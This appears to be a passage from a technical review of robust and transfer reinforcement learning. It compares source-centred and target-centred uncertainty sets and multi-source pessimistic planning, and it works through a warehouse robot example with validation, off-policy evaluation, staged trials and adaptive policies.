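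Every transition in these control tasks has a one-half chance of going to a random state, so long-term planning hardly matters. The values of the best and worst states can differ by at most twice the range of a single reward, whatever the discount factor, by the same argument that limited the gap between state values in a total variation ball. The experiment therefore tests how well a method estimates large tables of probabilities, and is less informative about errors that build up over a long task.

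An invented example with these kernels shows why the source-centred baseline does badly. Suppose one action leads to state A with probability 0.10 in the source and 0.40 in the target, and to state B with probability 0.40 in the source and 0.10 in the target. A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and every other state is worth 5. A second action always leads to states worth 5.

| Model used for planning | First action | Second action |
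|---|---|---|
| Source, no uncertainty set | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Source, radius 0.40 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Target, no uncertainty set | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Target, radius 0.10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The first action is better in the target, and it stays better when the planner allows for a further change of 0.1. Both plans based on the source choose the second action, so the large radius isn't the cause of the error. The same is true in case A of the two-route example.

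The experiment can't separate the effect of a poor source model from the effect of pessimism, because its baselines include neither an ordinary plan on the source model nor smaller radii around it. If the ordinary plan did just as badly, the poor result would be mostly due to the source model, and if it did better, mostly due to pessimism. Choosing the radius by the true mismatch also prevents the baseline from using the target samples that every other method received.

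Awad and colleagues separately tested the claim that knowing which parameters changed reduces the data needed. They described Cart Pole's transitions by a formula with four parameters per row, two of which differed between source and target. Estimating only those two gave a consistently smaller loss than using observed frequencies. But using observed frequencies means estimating all 240 next-state probabilities, so most of the advantage could come from knowing the formula. Comparing against an estimate of all four parameters would isolate the value of knowing which two had changed. Under their theory, that knowledge should reduce the error by only about 29%.

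They also checked their bound on the loss in Frozen Lake. The loss stayed below the bound at every sample size, and both shrank with more data. This is a weak test because the bound is so loose that a violation would have been surprising.

### Several sources and no target data

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, defend worst-case planning in the setting that suits it best. Their planner has no data from the target but can learn from several sources, each known to lie within a distance Γ of the target. The ball of radius Γ around each source therefore contains the target, so worst-case planning over any one of these balls gives a valid guarantee for the target.

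Several balls contain more information than one, since the target has to lie in all of them at once. Suppose an action leads to three states worth 10, 6 and 0. One source gives them probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), another gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and Γ is 0.2 in total variation. The planner can combine the two balls in different ways:

| Way of combining the sources | Lower bound on the expected value |
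|---|---|
| Average of the two worst cases | 4.9 |
| Higher of the two worst cases | 5.2 |
| Worst case over the intersection of the balls | 6.4 |

The intersection gives the best bound because the worst row of each ball lies outside the other. Zhang and colleagues list the intersection as an option but don't use it. A central server may need to see the source models to compute it, and in their setting the sources belong to separate parties, such as vehicles in a ride-sharing fleet, that don't want to share their models or raw data. A planner who owns all the simulators can run robust value iteration on the intersection, but must solve a small linear programme to find the worst row.

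Their two algorithms combine worst-case scores from the sources, one by taking the average and the other by taking the maximum. Each source keeps its own table of scores and updates it by robust value iteration. At intervals, the server collects the tables, combines them entry by entry and sends the result back. The combined scores remain safe because, for any state and action, every ball's lowest expectation is at most the expectation under the target. The average and the maximum of these lowest expectations are therefore also at most the target's expectation, and repeating the update preserves this property. The bound from the maximum is at least as high as both the bound from the average and the worst-case value for any one source.

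When the tables contain sampling noise, taking the maximum can push the bound above the true value, which it should never exceed. Suppose two sources both have a true score of 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The larger of the two estimates is 5.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues use a multilevel Monte Carlo method to remove this bias by comparing maxima computed from different numbers of samples. The correction takes more samples and computation. In a test on Cart Pole without a full correction, the bound still stayed below the true value.

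### A better bound and a better plan

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's loss in the target is at most the amount by which the bound underestimates some policy's value. The argument is the same as for a source-centred set that covers the target.

Their conclusion that a higher bound translates directly into better performance goes too far, because a lower bound on what each policy earns doesn't show which policy earns more. Suppose policy X would earn 6 in the target and policy Y would earn 5. If the bounds are 3 for X and 2 for Y, the planner chooses X. If a better method raises Y's bound to 4 and leaves X's at 3, the planner switches to Y and earns less, even though both bounds are still valid.

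A similar problem affects their argument that the maximum favours the sources most like the target. In the two-route example, suppose the short route succeeds with probability 0.5 in the target, 0.5 in one source and 0.9 in another, and Γ is 0.4. The worst cases are 0.1 for the identical source and 0.5 for the distant one, so the maximum uses the distant source. The resulting bound is exactly right, but it comes from the most optimistic source, and the method has no way to distinguish an optimistic source from one that is similar to the target.

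This matters if Γ is too small. With Γ = 0.25, the worst cases are 0.25 and 0.65. Using the maximum gives the short route a worst-case value of 6.5, so the planner takes it and receives 5, when the long route would have given 6. The average of the two worst cases is 0.45, so a planner using it correctly takes the long route. Intersecting the balls would also fail, because the distant source's ball no longer contains the target. The tightest bounds are therefore the most sensitive to an error in the assumed distance.

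### Results for the pessimistic plans

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, a robot collects empty cans by searching for them or waiting for someone to bring one. Searching earns a large reward if the robot finds a can, but drains the battery and incurs a large penalty if it doesn't. Waiting earns a small reward. A search succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.90 in the seven sources, but only 0.1 in the target. The uncertainty radius was 0.8, just enough to cover the target.

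The plan that averaged the sources without an uncertainty set kept searching, while both pessimistic plans tended to wait. In the target, the pessimistic plans earned nearly three times as much as the averaging plan. A second experiment, on a computing cluster that can accept or queue new tasks, had the same structure. Accepting a task overloads the cluster with probability 0.9 in the target, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 in the sources, and the pessimistic plans again earned nearly three times as much.

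Zhang and colleagues also scored the policies by their worst value over balls of different sizes around the target:

| Policy | Robot, radius 0.01 | Robot, radius 0.1 | Cluster, radius 0.01 | Cluster, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, average or maximum | 134 | 55 | 224 | 92 |
| Average of the sources, no uncertainty set | 53 | 48 | 93 | 83 |
| Ordinary plan on the true target | 148 | 68 | 253 | 119 |

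The ordinary plan on the true target had the highest worst-case value in every column and at the three intermediate sizes tested, even though it made no allowance for error and worst-case value is a measure that favors robust plans. The pessimistic plans reached 81% to 91% of its score for the robot and 78% to 88% for the cluster. These are good results for a planner with no target data, but they also show that a good target model can be worth more than pessimism about a bad one.

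A few target trials might have been enough here. If the robot searched ten times at one battery level, then with probability above 0.998, most of the searches would fail, which would show that the sources were far too optimistic. But nine in ten trials would fail, and each failure incurs the large penalty. This is a strong reason to avoid trials, though a planner who expects to run the robot for years may still find them worthwhile.

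In both experiments the target is worse than the sources, as in case B. If the robot's numbers were reversed, as in case A, the robot would wait under every plan based on the sources and miss the opportunity in the target. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over sources can outperform their method when the knowledge behind the uncertainty set is inaccurate.

The robot experiment is weak evidence about the value of using several sources, because all seven were nearly identical and the average and the maximum gave the same scores. Two established robust methods scored much lower, 61 and 54 at the smallest radius. But a worst-case plan based on one of these sources, with a radius of 0.8, should score close to the new methods, because the other six sources add almost nothing. The method that scored 54 uses an uncertainty set, yet it scored almost the same as the plan with no set.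 Its radius was probably too small to change the decision, so the comparison may mostly reflect the choice of radius.

A Frozen Lake test used more varied sources, two within 0.02 of the target in total variation and a third 0.3 away. Over ten random seeds, the maximum did better than the average, which gives the distant source as much weight as the others. A planner who knew all three distances could do better still by giving each source its own radius, an extension that Zhang and colleagues mention. A single radius has to be large enough for the distant source, which makes the balls around the two close sources at least 15 times as large as necessary.

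The most realistic test was a delivery problem in which new requests arrive while the vehicles are on the road. Both pessimistic methods produced an average route distance of 4.01, compared with 4.53 for averaging over the sources and 5.20 for learning from a single source. Their routes also needed fewer abrupt changes. The distance was about 11% lower than with averaging over the sources, a much smaller reduction than in the robot and cluster tests, and the reported spread around the two means (0.3 and 0.5) is large enough for the results to overlap.

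### Simulator data for a worst-case plan around the target

Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Hybrid Cross-domain Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner has a small, fixed dataset from the target and unlimited access to an imperfect simulator. It looks for a policy that performs well in the worst case over an uncertainty set centred on the target rather than on the simulator, which supplies extra data.

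Their test of an existing robust method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, clearly shows the need for extra data. They changed the stiffness of the front joint after training and found that the method performed much worse when it had been trained on a smaller data set.

HYDRO selects simulator transitions by estimating how much the difference between the simulator and the least favourable model in the uncertainty set affects performance. It discards transitions for which this estimate is unreliable and samples more often from those for which the estimated effect is small. Earlier methods kept the transitions most similar to the target data, but a worst-case plan depends on the least favourable model, and there are no data from that model to compare with.

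The corridor with the stairwell shows how the two criteria can conflict. In the target, the robot stays, advances or falls with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With a radius of 0.1, the least favourable row is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). An ordinary filter would penalise a simulator with this least favourable row because the robot falls more often than in the target, but the simulator's data are ideal for a planner who wants to guard against the worst case.

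Le Pham Van and colleagues report that HYDRO consistently outperformed existing methods across a range of tasks. This is evidence that a simulator can help a planner who has already centred the uncertainty set on the target. It doesn't show that the target is the better centre, because they define the problem with the target at the centre.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

None of these experiments tests the estimator of Awad and colleagues with wrong side information. The invented example with states A and B, where the true distance between source and target is 0.30, shows what could happen. If an engineer limits the distance to 0.10, the estimate for the first action settles at 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for the rest as target data accumulate. The first action then looks worth 4.5 and the second is worth 5, so the planner makes the wrong choice however many samples it has. Without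 the limit, ten samples of the first action are enough to rank it above the second with probability 0.89.

In this example, any limit below 0.15 (half the true distance) leads to the wrong choice in the long run. A useful experiment would vary the limits from well below to well above the true distance and report how the loss changes with the number of samples. The same test would suit the methods of Zhang and colleagues, whose radius of 0.8 also matched the true distance.

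The experiments also don't give both approaches the same amount of data. Zhang and colleagues give their planner no target data, while the smallest Cart Pole test of Awad and colleagues uses 480 target transitions, none of which help the source-centred baseline. A fair test would give both approaches the same target transitions. The source-centred planner could use them to choose its radius, or to test plans made with several radii and keep the best. The estimator would have to use them to set its distance limits or caps without an engineer's help.

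The budget should also include the reward the robot loses while collecting data, such as the penalty for each failed search. Reporting the total reward, including the trials, would show how long the robot has to run before the data improve its reward enough to make up for that loss.

Researchers should test the direction of the change separately, since it determines the outcome of the two-route example. They could keep the size of the mismatch fixed and make the target better than the source in half of the runs and worse in the other half. The robot and cluster experiments cover only harmful changes, and the grid experiments of Awad and colleagues change how predictable the moves are and reverse their direction at the same time.

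Their target data were also unusually complete, with samples spread evenly over all states and actions. Data from a working robot would have gaps, which is when an uncertainty set around the estimate is most useful.

Both groups ran their comparisons on computer models, where they could specify the target or change it at will. Their results can't show whether engineers do better by fitting a simulator to records from a physical robot or by training on many randomised versions of the simulator. Neither group tested a target that the planner's model cannot represent.

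## Choosing a method and checking it before deployment

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared training on randomised simulators with two methods that use target data: fitting a simulator's parameters and adapting a learned model. Their 19-kilogram two-legged robot had to walk with a 15-kilogram load or on a slippery floor. They trained it in one simulator and used another as the target. The two methods had about 30 minutes of target data.

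| Method | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation that excludes the target | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation that includes the target | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation, with a policy that infers conditions from recent movements | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with mass and friction fitted to target data | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to target data | 97% | 99% |

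Wide randomisation scored zero because the robot kept its balance by walking in a deep crouch, which Dai and colleagues counted as a failure. With the load, fitting the simulator worked about as well as adapting a learned model. On the slippery floor, the same fitting procedure estimated the coefficient of friction as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. Neither the choice of method nor the amount of data indicated that this would happen, so a planner needs to check the result as well as choose the method carefully.

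### Six questions to ask first

1. Can the planner gather target data safely? Trials are reasonable when a failure costs little compared with later earnings, or when someone can step in. Dai and colleagues collected data only with policies that had already learned to walk in simulation, some with moderate noise added to their actions. They leave the problem of getting informative data at low risk to future work.
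2. How many samples will each important state and action have? A row is important if a plausible change in it would change the plan. The total number of samples can hide gaps. In one simulated test, Dai and colleagues fixed the total at 40,000 transitions and varied the number of policies that collected them. The final policy's normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.
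3. How large is the mismatch, and what is the evidence? A manufacturer's tolerance is better evidence than a guess. Measuring the mismatch from target samples takes nearly as many samples as estimating the target itself.
4. Could the change be helpful? If it can only do harm, guarding against the worst case gives up little. If it might help, a planner needs target data to find out.
5. How much does a bad outcome cost compared with a missed gain? The planner should put both in the same units, since a rare collision can outweigh thousands of small savings.
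6. Will the target go on changing? If so, old records lose their value, and part of the radius has to stay however much data the planner collects.

The answers point to a starting method:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| No target data, and a failure would be catastrophic | Worst-case plan on a source-centred set, with radii from physical tolerances |
| No target data yet, but trials are safe and cheap | Trials of the actions that could change the plan, followed by another row of this table |
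| A few trials per action, and good evidence that the source is close | Source-centred set with a small radius, or an estimate constrained to stay near the source |
| Dozens of trials per important action, and a source that may be far off | Plug-in plan, or a set around the estimate if a failure costs much more than a missed gain |
| Many trials of some actions and few or none of others | A separate centre and radius for each row |
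| Ample data and a stable target | Plug-in plan |
| A target that keeps changing | Estimate from recent data with an allowance for further change, or an adaptive policy |

### A robot in a new warehouse

A company moves a robot from an old warehouse, where it has years of records, to a new one. On each trip the robot carries a box from storage to a packing table, which earns 10 if nothing goes wrong. It makes three choices on the way:

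- It can climb a ramp or take a lift. The lift always works but costs 3 in lost time. If the robot slips on the ramp, it returns to storage and the trip earns nothing.
- It can cross the hall by a direct lane or go round the edge. The edge is safe but costs 1.3. A collision in the lane costs 200 and ends the trip.
- It can unload quickly or carefully. Careful unloading always works but costs 1. If quick unloading fails, the box earns nothing.

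Staff have tried the ramp and quick unloading 50 times each in the new warehouse. They have tried nothing else there.

| | Old warehouse | Trials in the new warehouse | Engineers' limit on the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the ramp | 0.50 | 45 of 50 | none |
| Collision in the lane | 0.002 | none | 0.02, from braking tests |
| Success of quick unloading | 0.96 | 48 of 50 | 0.03, from the conveyor's specifications |

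The planner works backwards from the packing table. For the two actions with trials, a Hoeffding radius of 0.21 covers both at once with 95% confidence. With that radius, the set around the estimate for quick unloading includes a success probability of 0.75, at which quick unloading is worth 7.5, less than the 9 from careful unloading. The engineers' set around the old warehouse's figure goes no lower than 0.93, so under that set quick unloading is worth at least 9.3. The results of the 50 trials are consistent with the engineers' limit, so the planner centres its set on the source model and chooses quick unloading.

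If reaching the table is worth 9.3, going round the edge of the hall is worth 8.0. The lane is worth 8.9 at the old collision rate but only 4.7 at 2.2%, the highest rate the engineers allow. The planner therefore chooses the edge, giving up at most 1.3 a trip to avoid a possible loss of 3.3. The lane is better only if fewer than 0.62% of crossings end in a collision, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 480 crossings without a collision. After 50 clean crossings, the rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

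For the ramp, the planner relies on the target data. If p is the chance of success, the ramp is worth 8p, compared with 5 for the lift. The old warehouse's success rate gives the ramp a value of 4.0, so every source-centred plan uses the lift. The trials give 7.2, and even the lowest probability in the set around that estimate, 0.69, gives 5.5, so the planner takes the ramp.

The planner keeps the source model's rows for the aisles. There are no trials there, but no choice depends on the aisles, and their floors and shelves match the old ones. The set is still rectangular, so robust value iteration works as before. Awad and colleagues use one radius for all rows, but here a radius wide enough for the ramp would be too wide for unloading.

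Suppose the true figures in the new warehouse are 0.88 for the ramp, 0.015 for collisions in the lane and 0.95 for quick unloading. We can compare the mixed plan with plans that use a single method throughout:

| Method | Choices | Average earned per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the source | lift, lane, quick | 3.36 |
| Source-centred set, radius 0.4 for all rows | lift, edge, careful | 4.70 |
| Plug-in, with source rows where there are no trials | ramp, lane, quick | 5.59 |
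| Set around the estimate, with no limit where there are no trials | ramp, edge, careful | 6.78 |
| A centre and radius for each row | ramp, edge, quick | 7.22 |

The order of the plans depends on the true figures. If the lane is as safe as in the old warehouse, the plug-in plan earns 7.99 a trip and the mixed plan still earns 7.22, so guarding against collisions lowers the return by about 0.8 a trip.

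The planner should also ask why the ramp turned out so much better than the old one. If the new floor has a coating that grips better, the coating will also change how the robot brakes in the lane and lines up with the conveyor. A large surprise in one row is a reason to recheck the engineers' limits for the other rows.

### Checking the model and the set

The planner can set aside some target data before fitting, then compare how probable those data are under each model. Suppose the planner estimates the ramp from 30 trials with 27 successes and holds out 20 trials with 18 successes. The held-out trials have a log-likelihood of −6.5 under the estimate and −13.9 under the source, so they are about 1,600 times as probable under the estimate. For unloading, the two log-likelihoods would be almost the same.

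The estimate fails this check if its score is no better than the source model's. It also fails if the held-out trials include an outcome to which it assigns zero probability, because the log-likelihood is then minus infinity. This can easily happen with few data.

A model for a long task needs to be tested over many steps, because small errors accumulate when its predictions become its next inputs. Dai and colleagues therefore compared predictions with records over 100 steps. They also found that a model trained on data from one policy predicted steady walking for another policy that fell immediately in the reference simulator. Held-out data from the first policy could not have revealed this error, so at least some held-out records should come from behaviour close to that of the policy the planner intends to use.

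The planner should then check whether the target data are plausible under any model in the uncertainty set. The lowest success probability in the engineers' set for quick unloading is 0.93. Even at that probability, 42 or fewer successes in 50 trials would happen only about 2% of the time, so that result would cast serious doubt on the set. If the engineers had claimed that the ramp was within 0.1 of its old figure, the 45 successes would have ruled this out almost completely, since the chance of that many under the claim is about three in a million.

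This check has little power to detect problems involving rare events, and none for actions that nobody has tried. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) makes the same point about medical prediction. Data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where different things can happen to patients.

### Varying the radius

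A planner who isn't sure of a radius can compute the plan for a range of radii and see where it changes:

| Choice | Radius used | Radius at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.21 | 0.275 |
| Edge of the hall | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Quick unloading | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The edge is the best choice unless the engineers have overestimated the possible mismatch about fivefold. Quick unloading is the best choice unless they have underestimated theirs by half. The ramp has the smallest margin relative to its radius, so more trials would help most there. If the best choice changes very close to the chosen radius, the plan depends on a number that nobody knows precisely. If it never changes, as with the ramp in the old warehouse's model, the planner should examine the centre instead.

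Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, subtracting a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward. A larger penalty has much the same effect as a wider uncertainty set. Across 12 data sets for simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a penalty of 0.2 and 57.4 with a penalty of 5. However, a setting that works well on average can be poor for a particular problem. On one data set for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

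The plan's guaranteed value also has to be better than the guarantee from doing nothing or from the safest plan available. In the warehouse, the safe plan of taking the lift, the edge and careful unloading always earns 4.7, and the mixed plan guarantees 5.5. If the best guarantee were below 4.7, the worst-case calculation would contain an error, because the safe plan was one of its options. If it were exactly 4.7, the planner would have no reason, based on this uncertainty set, to do anything new. The company earns zero by leaving the robot switched off, so if even the best guarantee is below zero, the planner needs better data or shouldn't deploy the robot.

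### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records from one policy to estimate what another would earn. Suppose the 50 ramp trials came from 500 trips in which the robot chose the ramp at random one time in ten, and count each success as 8, the value of reaching the hall. To evaluate a policy that always takes the ramp, we weight each trip by

probability of its action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

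Trips by the ramp get a weight of 10 and trips by the lift get 0. The weighted average over all 500 trips is 7.2, with a 95% error bar of about ±2.0. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips also gives 7.2, but the error bar shrinks to about ±0.7 because the result no longer depends on how many trips happened to use the ramp.

Error bars widen quickly when the policies differ in several places, because the weights multiply. If the new policy differs at three points and the old one took the new action a tenth of the time at each, only one trip in 1,000 matches the new policy. A set of 500 trips would probably contain none. The evaluation is too weak to support deployment if its error bar includes the value of the safer alternative, or if a handful of trips account for most of the total weight. It can't give any estimate for the lane, which has no trials. *Evaluating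 Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes the same problem of high variance when reweighting data to predict how a classifier would perform after a change.

The planner can avoid weights by running the new policy in the estimated model, but the model's errors then affect the evaluation. Dai and colleagues compared the returns their adapted models predicted with the returns policies earned in the target simulator, and found correlations of 0.85 with the load and 0.88 on the slippery floor. Correlations this high suggest that the models can help rank policies, but the predicted returns could still be inaccurate, because adding the same amount to every prediction wouldn't change the correlation.

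Some group of trips can also go badly even when the average is good. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user choose what may change and how small a group to consider, then look for the group of that size with the worst average loss. Suppose that six of the ten ramp trials with heavy boxes succeeded, and 39 of the 40 with light boxes. The heavy-box trips are then the worst fifth, with a success rate of 0.6, so the ramp is worth 4.8 with heavy boxes, less than the lift. The planner could send heavy boxes by the lift, or at least test the ramp further with them.

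Thams and colleagues object that it is often unclear how large the worst group should be. In their medical example, the worst fifth corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They prefer to limit how far a particular mechanism can change. If the warehouse manager expects at most 40% of boxes to be heavy, the ramp's success rate falls to 0.825, but the ramp is still worth 6.6. Both methods evaluate prediction models, so a planner who applies them to a policy must also account for how the policy's actions change later situations.

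### Choosing and judging on different data

A planner shouldn't use the same data to choose a radius and to judge the resulting policy, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose ten radii give ten policies, each truly worth 7.2, and the planner tests each one in 50 separate trials. If each policy's average score has a standard error of 0.34, the best of the ten will appear to be worth about 7.7.

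The simplest remedy is to set aside part of the data until the planner has chosen a policy. With 50 trials, setting aside 20 leaves only 30 for estimation and widens the final error bar, but choosing the policy doesn't bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues make better use of small samples by dividing them into parts. They identify the worst group using all but one part, measure its loss on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. This averages results from several fits, so a planner who does the same with policies learns how well the procedure works, which can differ from how well the final policy works.

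Published scores often don't separate tuning from evaluation. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set using the policy's performance in the true environment and reported the best results, which they say is common practice for these benchmarks. Someone planning for a new warehouse can't tune this way before deployment.

### A staged trial

Before the robot works alone, staff can supervise a limited number of trips and stop early if too many fail. They should write down the stopping rule before the first trip. For the ramp, they might plan 20 trips and stop at the fifth failure. If the true success rate is 0.9, they will stop by mistake about 4% of the time. If it is 0.6, a rate at which the lift is the better choice, they will stop about 95% of the time.

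For the lane, the rule would be to stop at the first collision, but passing a trial of 20 crossings would mean little, because a policy with a collision rate of 0.022 would still have a 64% chance of completing them all cleanly. Dai and colleagues tested their adapted policy on the physical robot five times in each condition. It succeeded four times with the load and all five times on an oiled floor, where the original policy always failed. This is encouraging, but a policy with a success rate of only 55% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five tests.

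Without a stopping rule, staff may end the trial when the results look good or explain away early failures. Repeated formal tests can also mislead them. If they test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. If the trial passes, the company should run a longer one with less supervision, then keep recording failures in case the target environment changes.

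### Policies that adapt during deployment

So far the planner has chosen a policy before deployment and kept it fixed. A third option is a policy that changes its behaviour based on how the target responds. The robot that tried the short route once and kept using it if that attempt succeeded was a simple example.

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) give a general argument for policies that adapt after deployment. A fixed data set is usually compatible with many models of the environment. If the planner gives each model a probability and maximises the average return over them, the best policy generally depends on all observations since deployment, because they show which models are more likely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems the best policy that uses only the current state performs far worse than the best adaptive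 policy.

In one example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and an image shows which one is unlocked. If the agent misreads the image, a fixed policy that always picks the most likely door pushes at the same locked door for the rest of the episode, while an adaptive policy tries another. In another example, a driver starts down a side street that may be faster than the main road and turns back if the traffic is bad. A pessimistic policy would never try the side street, because the data contain few trips along it.

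In both examples a mistake does little harm and is quickly recognised. The warehouse shows how much this matters. Suppose the planner gives equal probability to success rates of 0.5 and 0.9 on the ramp. After five successes in a row, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of 0.9. If the planner also gives equal probability to collision rates of 0.002 and 0.022 in the lane, the odds after 50 crossings without a collision are only 2.8 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and every crossing risks a loss of 200.

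Ni and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the short-route example, where a brief trial of the untried option loses a little if that option is worse and gains much more if it is better. They also tested an adaptive method on 33 sets of robot data. It achieved a new best average score on seven, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. Removing the policy's memory lowered the average score on one group of walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 75.8 but raised it on another from 64.7 to 66.8, so adaptation doesn't explain all of the method's success. The tests used the same environments that had produced the data, so the results are better evidence about gaps in the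 data than about a changed target.

Robot experiments test changed conditions more directly. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) reports adapting a flying robot's policy to an unknown disturbance within 5 seconds of training. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) attached weights to two legs of a four-legged robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, with gains on all five commands. In simulations where conditions gradually got worse, their method kept improving after a simpler version had levelled off.

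The robot in these tests adapted without measuring its reward. Instead, the method adjusted the policy towards actions for which a critic, a network trained to predict future reward, predicted high values. But the critic was trained in the source environment, so its predictions may be wrong where the target differs most. Alfarra and colleagues found that the simple version of this method could become unstable after severe changes. They added a term that discourages overconfident predictions and gave more weight to difficult situations. These changes helped in their tests but don't guarantee safety.

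In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should train policies to keep learning whenever deployment allows it. They accept that caution suits high-stakes uses and that adaptive policies may still need some of it. They also note that few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves through interaction, and that it remains unclear what guarantees are possible when the environment has changed.

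Adaptation also weakens the checks made before deployment, because a policy that keeps changing may soon differ from the one that passed the staged trial. The company can limit this by restricting where the robot may experiment. In the warehouse, the robot could use its own trips to learn when to take the ramp, where a failure means one lost delivery, but not be allowed to enter the lane. Staff could keep a copy of the approved policy and return to it if failures reach the limit they set for the trial.
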